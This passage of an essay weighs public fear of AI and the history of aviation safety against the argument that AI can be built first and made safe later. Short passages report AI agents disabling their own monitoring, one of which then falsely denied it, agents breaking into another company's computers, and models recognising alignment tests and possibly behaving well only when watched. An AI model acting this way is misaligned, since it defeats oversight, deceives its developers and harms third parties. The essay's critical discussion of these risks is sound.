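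### Trust as a third source of fear

People can also fear AI because someone they trust has told them it is dangerous. Almost nobody can inspect a large AI model, just as most people who avoid asbestos have never read a medical study about it. In both cases people rely on testimony, which is second-hand evidence. It is good evidence if the speaker is honest and knows the subject, and if the listener has some way to judge both. A fear that came from the extinction statement would therefore be based on testimony rather than on fiction or direct evidence.

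Neri and Cozman (2019), cited by Brauner and colleagues, argued that experts' public statements can make people more aware of existential risk, and that this awareness may come more from these statements than from actual incidents. The timing of some later polls fits this argument. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026 after a week of warnings, and The Express Tribune also linked that month's Politico poll to warnings from industry figures. But pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the news, so such polls are likely to follow warnings whether or not the warnings changed anyone's mind.

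Trust is also linked to whether people support restricting AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 wave of the AIMS survey, a national survey of Americans on AI, morality and sentience. People who trusted the government more, or saw more risk in AI, were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. Bullock and colleagues present these results as a baseline. The results cover only one year, so they can't show whether trust or fear changed first.

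Trust may help explain why concern about AI ending humanity has risen among American liberals but not conservatives, a split that neither films nor evidence explains well. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same incidents, but they probably differ in whose account they believe. Pew's earlier surveys show a related change. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in daily life, but by June 2025 the parties were level.

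If people choose whom to believe by political party rather than competence, their fear or calm is weaker evidence about the risk.

### Does the origin of a fear matter?

Even if the public's fear came entirely from films, which most of this evidence suggests it did not, that wouldn't make the fear mistaken. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he had found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but chemists tested the idea and benzene does have a ring. Similarly, whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off depends on how people build it, not on where the idea came from.

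A careful defender of the argument can accept this and make a more modest claim. If films would have frightened people just as much had AI been perfectly safe, then their fear tells us nothing about whether AI is dangerous. The defender is no longer calling the fear false, only denying that it is evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes the point exact:

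odds of danger, given the fear = odds of danger before × (chance of the fear if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the fear if AI is safe)

If the public is equally likely to be afraid whether AI is dangerous or safe, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of danger should still think so after learning that the public is afraid. If the fear depends slightly on the facts, and its probability is, say, 80% if AI is dangerous and 60% if it is safe, the fraction is 4/3 and the 10% rises to about 13%.

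This reply is sound, but it is less reassuring than people who use the argument usually want. Excluding the public's fear from the evidence doesn't lower the 10% or weaken the reasons researchers give for their warnings, which never depended on what the public felt. The reply also assumes that the fear is completely unrelated to the facts, and Pew's 2023 figures suggest that it isn't.

A fear can deserve some weight in decisions for reasons other than evidence. People usually expect a say over risks that others impose on them, even when they can't defend their view in technical terms. A government that overrides a widespread fear may lose the trust it needs to regulate the technology, even if it is right about the technology itself.

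Any rule for judging beliefs by their origins has to apply to hope as well as fear. Someone who expects AI to be a loyal assistant because of J.A.R.V.I.S., or a wise ruler because of Banks's Minds, has no better grounds than someone who expects Skynet. The same goes for the optimism of engineers who chose their careers because of a novel. Optimism can also come from financial interest. An executive's confidence in AI may be correct, but he would have a reason to express it even if it weren't.

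### Too much fear, or fear of the wrong thing?

People who blame fiction often conflate the claim that it increases fear with the claim that it misdirects fear towards machines with bodies and a hatred of people. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since a film might leave someone as worried as before but about the wrong danger.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for a London think tank, makes a strong case that films have misdirected the debate. Eden argues that nearly all serious writers on the risks of superintelligence reject the robot uprising and worry about a machine that is indifferent to people. Yet critics "often attack the plot of films", and some have attributed those plots to writers who had disowned them. On this account, films mislead sceptics at least as much as the fearful. A sceptic who shows that a computer has no reason to hate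 us has refuted Čapek's Radius, but may wrongly believe that he has also answered Turing and Good.

The public's worries show less sign of misdirection. In YouGov's survey of spring 2026, Americans were most often very concerned about fake video and audio (63%) and about a decline in human oversight of decisions (57%), neither of which depends on robots or hostile machines. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what first came to mind about AI, 52% thought of everyday consequences such as its effect on jobs and society, and 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential. Films may still shape how people imagine extinction, and pollsters can reinforce that image, as when YouGov's list of possible causes combined robots and AI in one answer.

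In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought harmless over-persistence might be the cause but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents had no bodies, and malice isn't needed to explain what they did, so a person who has learned from films to look for hostile robots could find the report reassuring. If fiction misdirects fear in this way, discounting the fear is the wrong remedy, because some of the people fiction has misled are not worried enough.

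## How flying became safe

The build-first argument depends on the history of aviation. Zuckerberg says people built planes first and then took care of flight safety. But the Wright brothers worked on control for four years before they fitted an engine, and American airlines had federal safety rules almost as soon as they had passengers. Still, engineers and officials also learned a great deal from wreckage.

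### Control before engines

In August 1896 the German engineer Otto Lilienthal stalled his glider, fell fifty feet and died the next day. He had made about two thousand glides, steering by shifting his weight. The news reached Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. They did little until 1899, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, although Orville later recalled that they had set to work at once on a better way to keep a machine balanced.

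Some of their rivals put power first. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, built a four-ton biplane with two steam engines. In 1894 it rose a few inches from its rails, broke through a guard rail and crashed (National Park Service, *What Dreams We Have*). The brothers preferred Lilienthal's approach, partly because they disliked the waste of putting expensive machinery "on wings which no one knew how to manage" (Wright and Wright, *The Early History of the Airplane*).

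In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a talk to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) said that others had partly solved the problems of wings and engines, but that balance and steering remained. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced him, called this the problem of "safety or that of stability" and said it had to be solved before the motor. At this stage, the work that would keep the pilot alive would also make the machine useful, so the Wright brothers didn't have to choose between safety and progress.

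Wilbur Wright thought Lilienthal had died because he had too little practice, having spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Beginners need practice to avoid accidents, but they may have a fatal one before they have had enough. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wright proposed hanging the glider from a 150-foot tower, with a rope and counterweight that would at least soften a fall. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1900), Chanute warned him that ropes could also be dangerous and recommended a sand hill. He also pointed Wright to an existing paper, "A programme for safe experimenting", so the Wrights were not the first to think about how to experiment safely.

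They chose Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina, for its steady wind, its remoteness and its miles of bare sand. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he would stay within a few feet of the ground, partly because a fall would stop his experiments. The brothers went up in stages:

- In 1899 Wilbur tested his steering method, which twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, on a kite five feet wide.
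- In 1900 they flew a full-sized glider mostly as a kite, working its controls from the ground with cords. On their first day at the dunes the wind was blowing at 25 miles an hour, and they decided not to fly. They made about a dozen glides the next day, when it had dropped to 14.
- In 1901 a larger glider lifted less than the published tables predicted, and it sometimes turned the wrong way.
- That winter they stopped trusting the tables and built a wind tunnel, in which they measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees.
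- In 1902 they added a fixed fin at the back of a new glider, which made the turning fault worse and the machine "absolutely dangerous". A movable rudder cured it. They made nearly 1,000 glides that September and October, some against winds of 36 miles an hour.

The Wrights added an engine only after this, and on 17 December 1903 Orville flew for 12 seconds. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* presents the brothers as a model of caution and argues that inventors who put power ahead of control failed. Its best-known example is Samuel Langley, whose machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. Maxim's failure is better evidence for this than Langley's, which is weak because Langley's machine had a flimsy frame and may have broken during the launch, before steering could matter.

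But Wilbur did not believe that anyone could make flying safe on paper. He told the Chicago engineers that a man who wanted perfect safety should "sit on a fence and watch the birds", while a man who wanted to learn had to get on the machine and try it. The brothers had left a serious problem unsolved in 1903. When they began to fly in circles in 1904, the machine sometimes tipped over sideways whatever the pilot did. They eventually found that it was losing speed in the turn, and that the pilot could regain speed by lowering the nose a little.

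### The crash that killed Thomas Selfridge

In September 1908 Orville Wright was demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army at Fort Myer, Virginia. On the 17th he fitted longer propellers to gain speed and took up Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge as a passenger. After about four minutes, part of a propeller blade broke off. The aeroplane dropped the last 75 feet almost vertically. Selfridge died that evening, the first person killed in a powered aeroplane. Orville survived with a broken thigh and broken ribs.

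Lieutenant Frank Lahm, who had watched the crash, examined the propeller, measured the site and interviewed about a dozen witnesses. In February 1909 he issued the first aeroplane accident report, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Father of Crash Investigation* (2018). He concluded that vibration had made a propeller hit a wire bracing the rear rudder. The blow broke the blade and tore the wire loose, and the rudder fell sideways. Wilbur inspected the wreck and disagreed. He thought one blade had split first, and the imbalance had then driven another into the wire.

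The Wrights began making heavier, stronger blades and bracing the propeller supports to keep the blades away from the wires, as Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003) describes. These changes addressed both possible causes, so the brothers could fix the aeroplane without settling the argument. In July 1909 Orville flew the Army's endurance test, with Lahm as his passenger.

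In 1900 Wilbur predicted that a pilot with proper control would descend slowly and land safely if the motor failed. The Army asked bidders for "some device to permit a safe descent" if the machinery failed. But at Fort Myer the broken propeller disabled the rudder, so the pilot lost power and control together. Years of gliding could hardly have exposed this fault, because gliders have no propellers.

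### Flying the mail

The US Post Office began a scheduled air mail service in May 1918. Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America* reports that several aircraft manufacturers had gone to Washington to argue against it because they doubted that aeroplanes were ready. Otto Praeger, the official in charge, went ahead anyway.

Roughly 200 pilots flew for the Post Office between August 1918 and September 1927, and 34 of them, about one in six, died in crashes. USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928*, which gives that count, calls the service "a working laboratory" in which bad weather exposed weak designs and trial and error corrected them. The service had 6,500 forced landings in its first five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants* (1993).

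Some deaths taught engineers nothing new, because everyone already knew that fog was dangerous. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* lists one pilot who lost control in fog in July 1919 and another who hit a tree that October while trying to land in poor visibility. In July 1919, after 15 crashes and two deaths in two weeks, pilots went on strike rather than take off in fog, and officials in Washington lost the power to decide whether it was safe to fly. HistoryNet says this made a significant difference, but any benefit is hard to see in the death totals. Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* counts 15 deaths in 1920 alone. However, the Post Office extended its route to San Francisco that year, and the extra miles and the mountains may have hidden some of the benefit.

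The service became safer. In 1919 there was about one death for every 115,000 miles flown. By about 1922 there had been only one death in the last million miles, according to former Postmaster General Will Hays in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955). That would be nearly a ninefold improvement, though Hays was asking the Senate for money at the time and had reason to choose a favorable period. He had also closed most of the minor routes. The Post Office then lit its landing fields and put flashing beacons every three miles between the fields from Chicago to Cheyenne, and regular night flights began in 1924.

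### Rules that the industry asked for

Aviation companies helped bring about their own regulation. According to a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at the urging of industry leaders, who believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential unless the federal government improved safety standards.

Supporters of federal rules had commercial reasons. People who thought flying was reckless would not buy tickets, and the most visible pilots were barnstormers, who toured the country doing stunts and selling rides. Barnstormers caused 66% of fatal accidents in 1924, according to *United States government role in civil aviation*. Federal rules would bind careless operators as well as careful ones. Opponents distrusted federal interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. Many other countries already regulated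 flying under a convention signed in Paris in 1919, which required airworthiness certificates and licensed crews for flights between member states. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

The first American regulations followed on 31 December 1926. Aircraft that flew between states needed a licence, as did their pilots, and failing to apply carried a $500 fine. William MacCracken, who ran the system, offered the first pilot's licence to Orville Wright. Wright declined, and according to the FAA, he said he didn't need a piece of paper to prove he had flown first.

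Regulators still certify both the design of an aircraft and each aircraft built to it. For a type certificate, which covers the design, the manufacturer submits drawings, calculations and test results, and the regulator checks them against published standards before airlines can carry passengers in the aircraft. An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft and depends on its owner maintaining it. If a fault is found later, the regulator can order every owner of that type to inspect or repair their aircraft, so one crash can lead to changes in hundreds of aircraft.

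### Crashes that changed the rules

On 31 March 1931 a wing broke off a Fokker airliner over Kansas. All eight people on board died, including Knute Rockne, Notre Dame's football coach and one of the most famous men in America. Investigators suspected that damp had weakened the glue inside the wooden wing, where inspectors could not easily see it. The government briefly grounded the type and ordered closer inspections, and airlines moved to metal aircraft. Officials had usually kept their findings about particular crashes to themselves, but public interest in Rockne forced them to discuss this one openly.

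The British Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 and flew at 480 miles an hour, more than twice the speed of the propeller-driven DC-3. In January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of changes based on guesses about the cause, and began flying them again in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

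This time engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of an opening. Repeated stretching had cracked the metal, which is called fatigue. The manufacturer had tested for fatigue before the crashes and had put a section of cabin through more than 15,000 cycles of pressure. But it had first put the same section under a much higher pressure, which happened to make the metal around the openings more resistant to cracking, so the test overestimated how long the cabin would last. Later designers tried to make sure that a crack could not spread far before an inspector found it.

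By contrast, the danger behind the Grand Canyon collision of 30 June 1956 was already known. Two airliners flew into each other in clear, uncrowded airspace, where their pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. All 128 people aboard died. American air traffic had more than doubled since the war, but the FAA admits that little had been done about the risk of collision. According to an FAA report cited in Kennedy's article on the agency's origins, there were 32 mid-air collisions involving at least one passenger plane between 1938 and 1960, of which 22 were fatal.

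After a public outcry, the United States spent $250 million modernising air traffic control, according to the Enterprise Services Center's *MMAC Celebrates 75 Years*. Changing the law took longer. In the spring of 1958 military jets hit two more airliners, and the day after the second collision Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to put a single agency in charge of the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. President Eisenhower signed it as the Federal Aviation Act that August.

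### Investigators with no stake in the answer

Lahm was a capable investigator, but he had flown with Orville days before the crash he investigated. The Commerce Department had a worse conflict of interest. It ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by and also investigated crashes in which those beacons might have failed. After a 1935 airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the department blamed the airline and its crew, while a Senate committee blamed the department.

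In 1938 Congress created a separate three-member Air Safety Board, but President Roosevelt abolished it two years later. Its duties went to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules and so might have to find fault with its own work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over in 1967 and has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975.

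NTSB investigators collect the wreckage, the flight recorders and the maintenance records, interview survivors and witnesses, and publish a probable cause. They then recommend changes for the FAA, airlines or manufacturers to make. The board can't compel anyone to make these changes, so it doesn't have to weigh what they would cost an airline. People suing for damages can't use its official report as evidence in court, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet.

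### Learning from people who nearly crashed

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood how low they could safely fly and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to warn TWA's.

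The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to run it instead. The scheme works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong on a form, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report, telephone the person if they need more detail, then return the strip and remove anything else that could identify them.
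3. They warn the FAA or the airlines about urgent hazards and add the report to a public database.
4. If the FAA finds out about the mistake in some other way, it will normally not fine the person or suspend their licence, as long as they reported it within ten days and did not break the rule deliberately. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a mistake is. Warnings also prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found, in existing records, more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport.

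### How much safer flying became

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* gives American figures for fatal airline accidents and distance flown, in aircraft-miles, going back to 1960. An aircraft-mile is one mile flown by one aircraft, however many people it carries. Dividing accidents by distance gives the rate in the last column.

| Year | Fatal accidents | Aircraft-miles (millions) | Fatal accidents per billion aircraft-miles |
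|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 17 | 1,130 | 15.0 |
| 1970 | 8 | 2,685 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 1 | 2,924 | 0.3 |
| 1990 | 6 | 4,948 | 1.2 |
| 2000 | 3 | 7,521 | 0.4 |

The rate of fatal accidents per mile was about 38 times lower in 2000 than in 1960. By 2010, when the Bureau of Transportation Statistics recorded one fatal accident in 7.538 billion miles, it was about 113 times lower. Comparisons between single years depend heavily on luck, since a second fatal accident in 2010 would have halved that improvement. A decade is a better guide. From 1990 to 1999 there were 34 fatal accidents in 57.6 billion miles, or 0.59 per billion, about 25 times lower than the 1960 rate. Deaths fluctuate even more than accidents, with one in 1980 and 526 in 1985.

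The improvement continued after 2000. The NTSB counted 71 fatal accidents on U.S. airlines from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020).

The earlier air mail service had one death per 115,000 miles. Its pilots normally flew alone, so each death usually meant one fatal crash. That makes the rate roughly 8,700 fatal crashes per billion miles, nearly 600 times the airline rate in 1960.

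### Where the improvement came from

The Wrights' early work made it possible to learn to fly without dying. Nobody was killed in their machines from the first glider in 1900 until Selfridge's fatal flight in 1908. But the air mail figures show how dangerous aeroplanes still were in 1919, so far more of the improvement in deaths per mile came after people had begun to fly than before.

Some safety regulation was in place before many people had begun to fly. American airlines started regular passenger services at about the time of the 1926 Act, and few could cover their costs from fares before the mid-1930s. Most people who have ever bought an airline ticket in the United States have therefore flown in a government-certified aircraft with a government-licensed pilot.

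Accidents made flying safer both by revealing unknown dangers and by prompting action on known ones. The Comet crashes revealed a flaw that careful engineers had tested for and missed. Engineers learned little from the Grand Canyon collision, since they already knew that two aircraft could meet in an empty sky, but it persuaded politicians to pay for a remedy. The TWA crash of 1974 falls somewhere between, because a few people knew about the danger but had no way to tell the others. Some reforms that followed crashes could therefore have been made without them.

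The effect of rules is harder to isolate, because so many of them followed accidents. Private flying offers some evidence, because it has had the same century of engineering but has looser rules. In 2024 it had 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, about 120 times the airlines' rate for 2001 to 2017. Rules can't explain all of that gap, since private pilots also tend to have less training, simpler aircraft and no second pilot to catch mistakes. But some of those differences result from rules, because the law requires airlines to fly with two qualified pilots and to keep testing them.

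Flying became safer partly because of changes airlines made for other reasons. Between 1960 and 1970, when the accident rate fell fivefold, airlines replaced most of their piston engines with jets. They bought jets mainly for speed and lower running costs, but jet engines also fail less often. The new federal agency was expanding radar coverage in the same years, so accident counts alone are not enough to tell how much each change contributed.

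## The argument that AI, like the aeroplane, should be built first and made safe later

The strongest form of the build-first argument is that aeroplanes became safe through use, and that nobody could have made them safe beforehand because even careful people had bad information. The Wrights found that the published tables of lift were wrong, and half a century later the Comet's makers tested for metal fatigue and missed the flaw. On this view, AI systems are also too complicated to get right on paper, and engineers can correct them after each failure. AI will therefore become safe in the same way, and waiting for proof of safety would only delay the experience needed to make it safe.

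### LeCun and the turbojet

Zuckerberg made the argument in a few sentences in Berlin. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Zuckerberg's company, has been making it for years. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks.

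In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun thought this was the wrong kind of goal. He wrote on Twitter that "one doesn't just 'solve' the safety problem for turbojets", or for cars, rockets or human societies, and that engineers make things reliable by refining them continuously. In an exchange with Musk the same year, he added that there was nothing to make safe yet, because there was not even a blueprint for human-level AI.

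*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, quotes LeCun comparing worry about superhuman AI with worry about turbojet safety in 1920, 19 years before the first jet aircraft flew. He wrote that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. In May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling very intelligent AI, LeCun replied that people first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

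Yann LeCun made his fullest version of this argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He argued that engineers made turbojets safe by fine-tuning the design over decades, not by discovering a general principle of safety, and that manufacturers have no separate safety group because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet".

He also explained why he expects mistakes with AI to be survivable. In his view, machines will reach the intelligence of a cat or a parrot before they reach ours, and engineers will improve the guardrails on the way. Many groups will build these machines, so well-behaved systems can police any that go wrong, and no machine will want to dominate people unless someone builds that desire into it. He conceded that the language models of the day were not controllable, but he is counting on a different design, in which a system can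 only pursue a set objective within set limits.

By July 2025 LeCun was comparing AI with a modern airliner. In dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he says an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that governments regulate jetliners very heavily and AI hardly at all. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because they can do so little harm. But he admitted that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem".

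By LeCun's own account, early AI should resemble early flying, so a modern jetliner is the wrong comparison. Jetliners are the product of the decades of refinement he describes, which AI has not yet had. Early flying was dangerous, and about one in six of the US Post Office's first air mail pilots died in crashes.

In October 2026, Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). This claim is more cautious than Zuckerberg's because it makes safety depend on standards, which can hardly come later.

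### Is there a blueprint now?

LeCun's claim that there is nothing yet to make safe depends on the state of the technology, which has changed a great deal since 2023. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that its meaning has shifted.

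Astra's results were uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese analysis, reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test but only 41.4% on a test of automating office work. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar settings without telling it the rules, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The ARC-AGI-3 team said it did not claim the model was AGI.

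In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, since a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months.

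LeCun had already said in Seoul that current AI reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. He also pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car drives itself everywhere without help, although teenagers learn to drive in hours (Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

He may be right that some other design will be the first to match people in the physical world. But that no longer supports the claim that there is nothing to make safe, because companies now run systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and in July some of OpenAI's broke into another company's computers.

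People can also find faults in a design before anyone builds it. LeCun has published a sketch of the kind of AI he favours, and he expects the finished machine to be controllable and even kind. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this would require solving a hard technical problem, which nobody has solved, with the module that scores how well things are going for the system. He could be wrong, since there is no machine to check his argument against. But engineers can look for the specific problem he describes before they build anything powerful.

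### Crawford's reading of the Wrights

In his Roots of Progress essay on the Wrights, Jason Crawford asks how people should develop a technology that might bring catastrophe. For the Wrights, the catastrophe was dying in a crash.

Part of Crawford's answer supports LeCun. No theory of the time was good enough to guide the Wright brothers, and they could not have solved the problem of control without building machines and trying them. But they also arranged their experiments, including their use of kites and soft sand, so that they would survive their mistakes and learn from them. Crawford doesn't claim that the Wrights' method transfers directly to AI, and he thinks experts in each field have to judge how careful to be.

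He also points out that the Wrights were lucky that the dangers of flying were obvious. Early X-ray technicians tested their machines on their bare hands, not knowing that the rays were harmful, and many later had their hands amputated. They had plenty of experience with the machines but learned of the danger too late. People learn safety well from experience only when the harm comes quickly and they can tell what caused it.

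Knowing about a danger isn't always enough to prevent an accident. The physicist Louis Slotin worked at Los Alamos, where everyone understood radiation, and he died after a demonstration in which only a hand-held screwdriver kept a plutonium core from going critical.

Leaving the judgement to experts worked well for the Wrights partly because they flew the glider themselves, whereas an AI developer who misjudges the risk may not be the person harmed.

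### What the history supports

The claim that people built planes first and then took care of safety is wrong about the Wright brothers and misleading about American airlines. Zuckerberg's further claim, that nobody would have built a plane if people had focused on safety first, is even weaker, because the Wrights put control first and were the ones who succeeded.

LeCun has a stronger case, because engineers did refine jet engines over decades. However, improving an engine's performance doesn't always make it safer. Before an engine goes into airline service, its maker has to show that the casing can contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed. Strengthening the casing adds weight but no thrust, so an engineer who cared only about performance wouldn't do it. Somebody has to insist on it purely for safety.

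With these corrections, the history still shows that nobody can make a complicated machine safe without using it, but not that safety work can wait until the machine is finished.

### A technology that turned out well

People who use aviation as a precedent for AI chose it knowing that flying became safe. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing a general lesson from cases selected because they turned out well.

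LeCun's other examples have the same fault. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He concluded that people always say such things about new technology. The investor Marc Andreessen argued similarly from the myth of Prometheus and the benefits of fire. But writing, printing, trains and fire are all technologies we kept. Anyone could compile such a list whether nine in ten frightening technologies had turned out well or only one in ten, so we can't use it to judge whether AI will turn out well.

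A fair sample of technologies that were built before they were safe would include pesticides that did lasting damage and food additives that turned out to cause cancer. It would also include the airship, a particularly good comparison because it comes from the same industry and decades as the aeroplane. Engineers built airships, flew passengers in them, investigated the crashes and improved the designs. Aeroplanes became safe this way, but passenger airships never recovered after the *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people.

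A defender can answer that this is how the method should work, since people try things and drop the ones that fail. That is reasonable, and the airship supports it, but it replaces the claim that AI will become safe through use with the weaker claim that we will be able to give it up if it doesn't. Airlines could give up airships easily because they had aeroplanes. Giving up AI would be much harder, because more than a billion people use it and rival companies and governments are competing to build it.

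Others reply that existing laws will keep AI safe, as they do other products. They probably will in some areas, such as lending, where laws against discrimination apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. But those laws are safety measures that existed before the technology, so relying on them fits poorly with the argument for building first and adding safety later.

### A crash that spares nobody

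People can learn from an accident only if some of them survive it. The 1908 crash killed Selfridge, but the Wrights strengthened their propellers and flew again the next summer. An AI accident that killed everybody on Earth would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

People who raise this objection sometimes prefer a comparison with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Some of those physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and since they couldn't safely find out by trial and error, they did the calculation before the first test.

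LeCun replies that AI will not fail like that. He argues that progress will be gradual, so the failures will be small and come early, while the machines are no cleverer than a cat, and engineers will learn something from each one before the next version. In a 2025 interview, he observed that language models had been in use for some time and the world had not ended. That is evidence about those models, but it is weaker evidence about much more capable ones, for the same reason that the Wrights could learn little about propellers from safe glides.

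A gradual rise in AI's ability does not guarantee a gradual rise in harm. A small improvement may allow a system that had done no damage to get past its safeguards and do a lot. Engineers also need time between versions. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that people have had thousands of years to learn how human intelligence goes wrong and still don't get along, while AI has a different mix of skills and is changing much faster.

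LeCun's idea that good systems will police bad ones could help with this if the good ones don't have the same fault. Copies of one model share their faults, just as every Comet had the same weak openings in its cabin. When an aircraft type has a fault, regulators can order every owner to ground or repair it. LeCun also wants companies to publish their models openly, so that more people can examine them and a handful of firms can't control them. Those are good reasons, but once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model, nobody can make them all stop using it.

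### Machines that may recognise a test

A wing bends in the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, so a test flight is good evidence about later flights. Some AI models, however, behave as though they can tell a test from real use. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes tests of an early version of Anthropic's newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend.

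Critics of the aviation comparison imagine aeroplanes that fly perfectly for forty years, until everyone depends on them, and then all crash on the same day. No aircraft could do that, but an AI system could do something like it without hating anyone, if training had taught it to behave well when it seemed to be under observation. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it. But its good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence, just as a driver's care beside a police car is weak evidence of how they drive when no police are nearby.

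Aircraft tests can also mislead, as the Comet's did, but that error was accidental, and engineers corrected it with a more realistic test. More realistic tests should help with AI too, as long as testers can develop new ones faster than models learn to recognise them.

### People who never boarded

Most of the people killed by aeroplanes before flying became safe had chosen to fly. They could refuse, as the mail pilots did when they went on strike over flying in fog. Passengers who distrusted aeroplanes could take the train, so airlines had a strong reason to make flying safer.

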